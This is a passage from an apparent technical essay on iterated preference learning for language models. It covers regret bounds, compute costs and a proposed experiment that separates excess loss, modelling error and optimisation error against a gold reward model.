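| Self-play bound that keeps rivals at 20 nats below a 55 per cent win rate | 4,000 |
| Average prediction regret of 0.0002 nats, if it equals 1/T | 5,000 |
| The same regret, if it equals 1/√T | 25 million |

Loops can run for more rounds when each round is smaller. Gauthier and colleagues ran their Llama-3.2-1B test for 500 rounds, but used only one prompt in each. Full rounds are slow even for small models. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours for four rounds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, 4,000 rounds would take about four years for each seed, not counting the time to grade the policies.

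Measuring regret directly would remove the need for these worst-case figures, but none of these projects reports regret, modelling error and the performance of every policy together.

### An experiment that would measure all three

The setup of Wolf and colleagues needs only a few changes. The gold model should give a preference probability p for each pair, and the learner should receive one label drawn with that probability. One response in each pair should come from the supervised model, which serves as ν, and the other from π_t. Limiting all reward differences to 2 points would allow a direct comparison with the bound.

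Researchers would then record four things.

- **Excess loss:** the KL divergence between p and the prediction of r_t on fresh pairs, averaged over rounds.
- **Modelling error:** the excess loss of one reward model of the same size, fitted afterwards to a very large sample of pairs from all rounds. The rest of the average excess loss is regret.
- **Optimisation error:** how far π_t falls short of best-of-20 sampling under r_t.
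- **Performance:** the gold score of every π_t, compared with the best of 20 supervised responses as chosen by the gold model.

An experiment with a fixed budget of 16,000 labels could compare runs of 4, 16 and 64 rounds, using smaller batches for more rounds, with runs that spend the whole budget on the supervised model's responses and train once. Wolf and colleagues had no such single-round control, so they could not say whether four rounds beat one round with four times the labels. The longest runs would take about 23 days per seed on one A100. Repeating the experiment at η = 10 as well as η = 10,000 would show whether a real KL penalty changes the result.

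A second gold model should combine several groups of judges whose majority preferences form a cycle, because the theory predicts the largest gap between the last policy and the mixture in that case. Researchers would then train rivals against the last policy and against the mixture, and compare the rivals' win rates.

A smaller version of the experiment with people would need several labels for each pair. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on single judgements, training on pairs with unanimous labels appeared to make no difference, and accuracy was 59.0 per cent before and after. On test pairs where three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8 to 70.9 per cent. The experiment should still keep every pair, because dropping the disputed ones would hide misfit.

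The most useful experiment would measure how closely the shortfall follows excess loss across designs. At an excess of 0.005 nats, the bound against best-of-20 sampling is 1.4 points, but the actual shortfall might be only 0.1. If designs with half the excess loss consistently had smaller shortfalls, developers could use excess loss as a warning sign even if the bound is loose. If the two were unrelated, lower regret would be a poor indication that the policy had improved.
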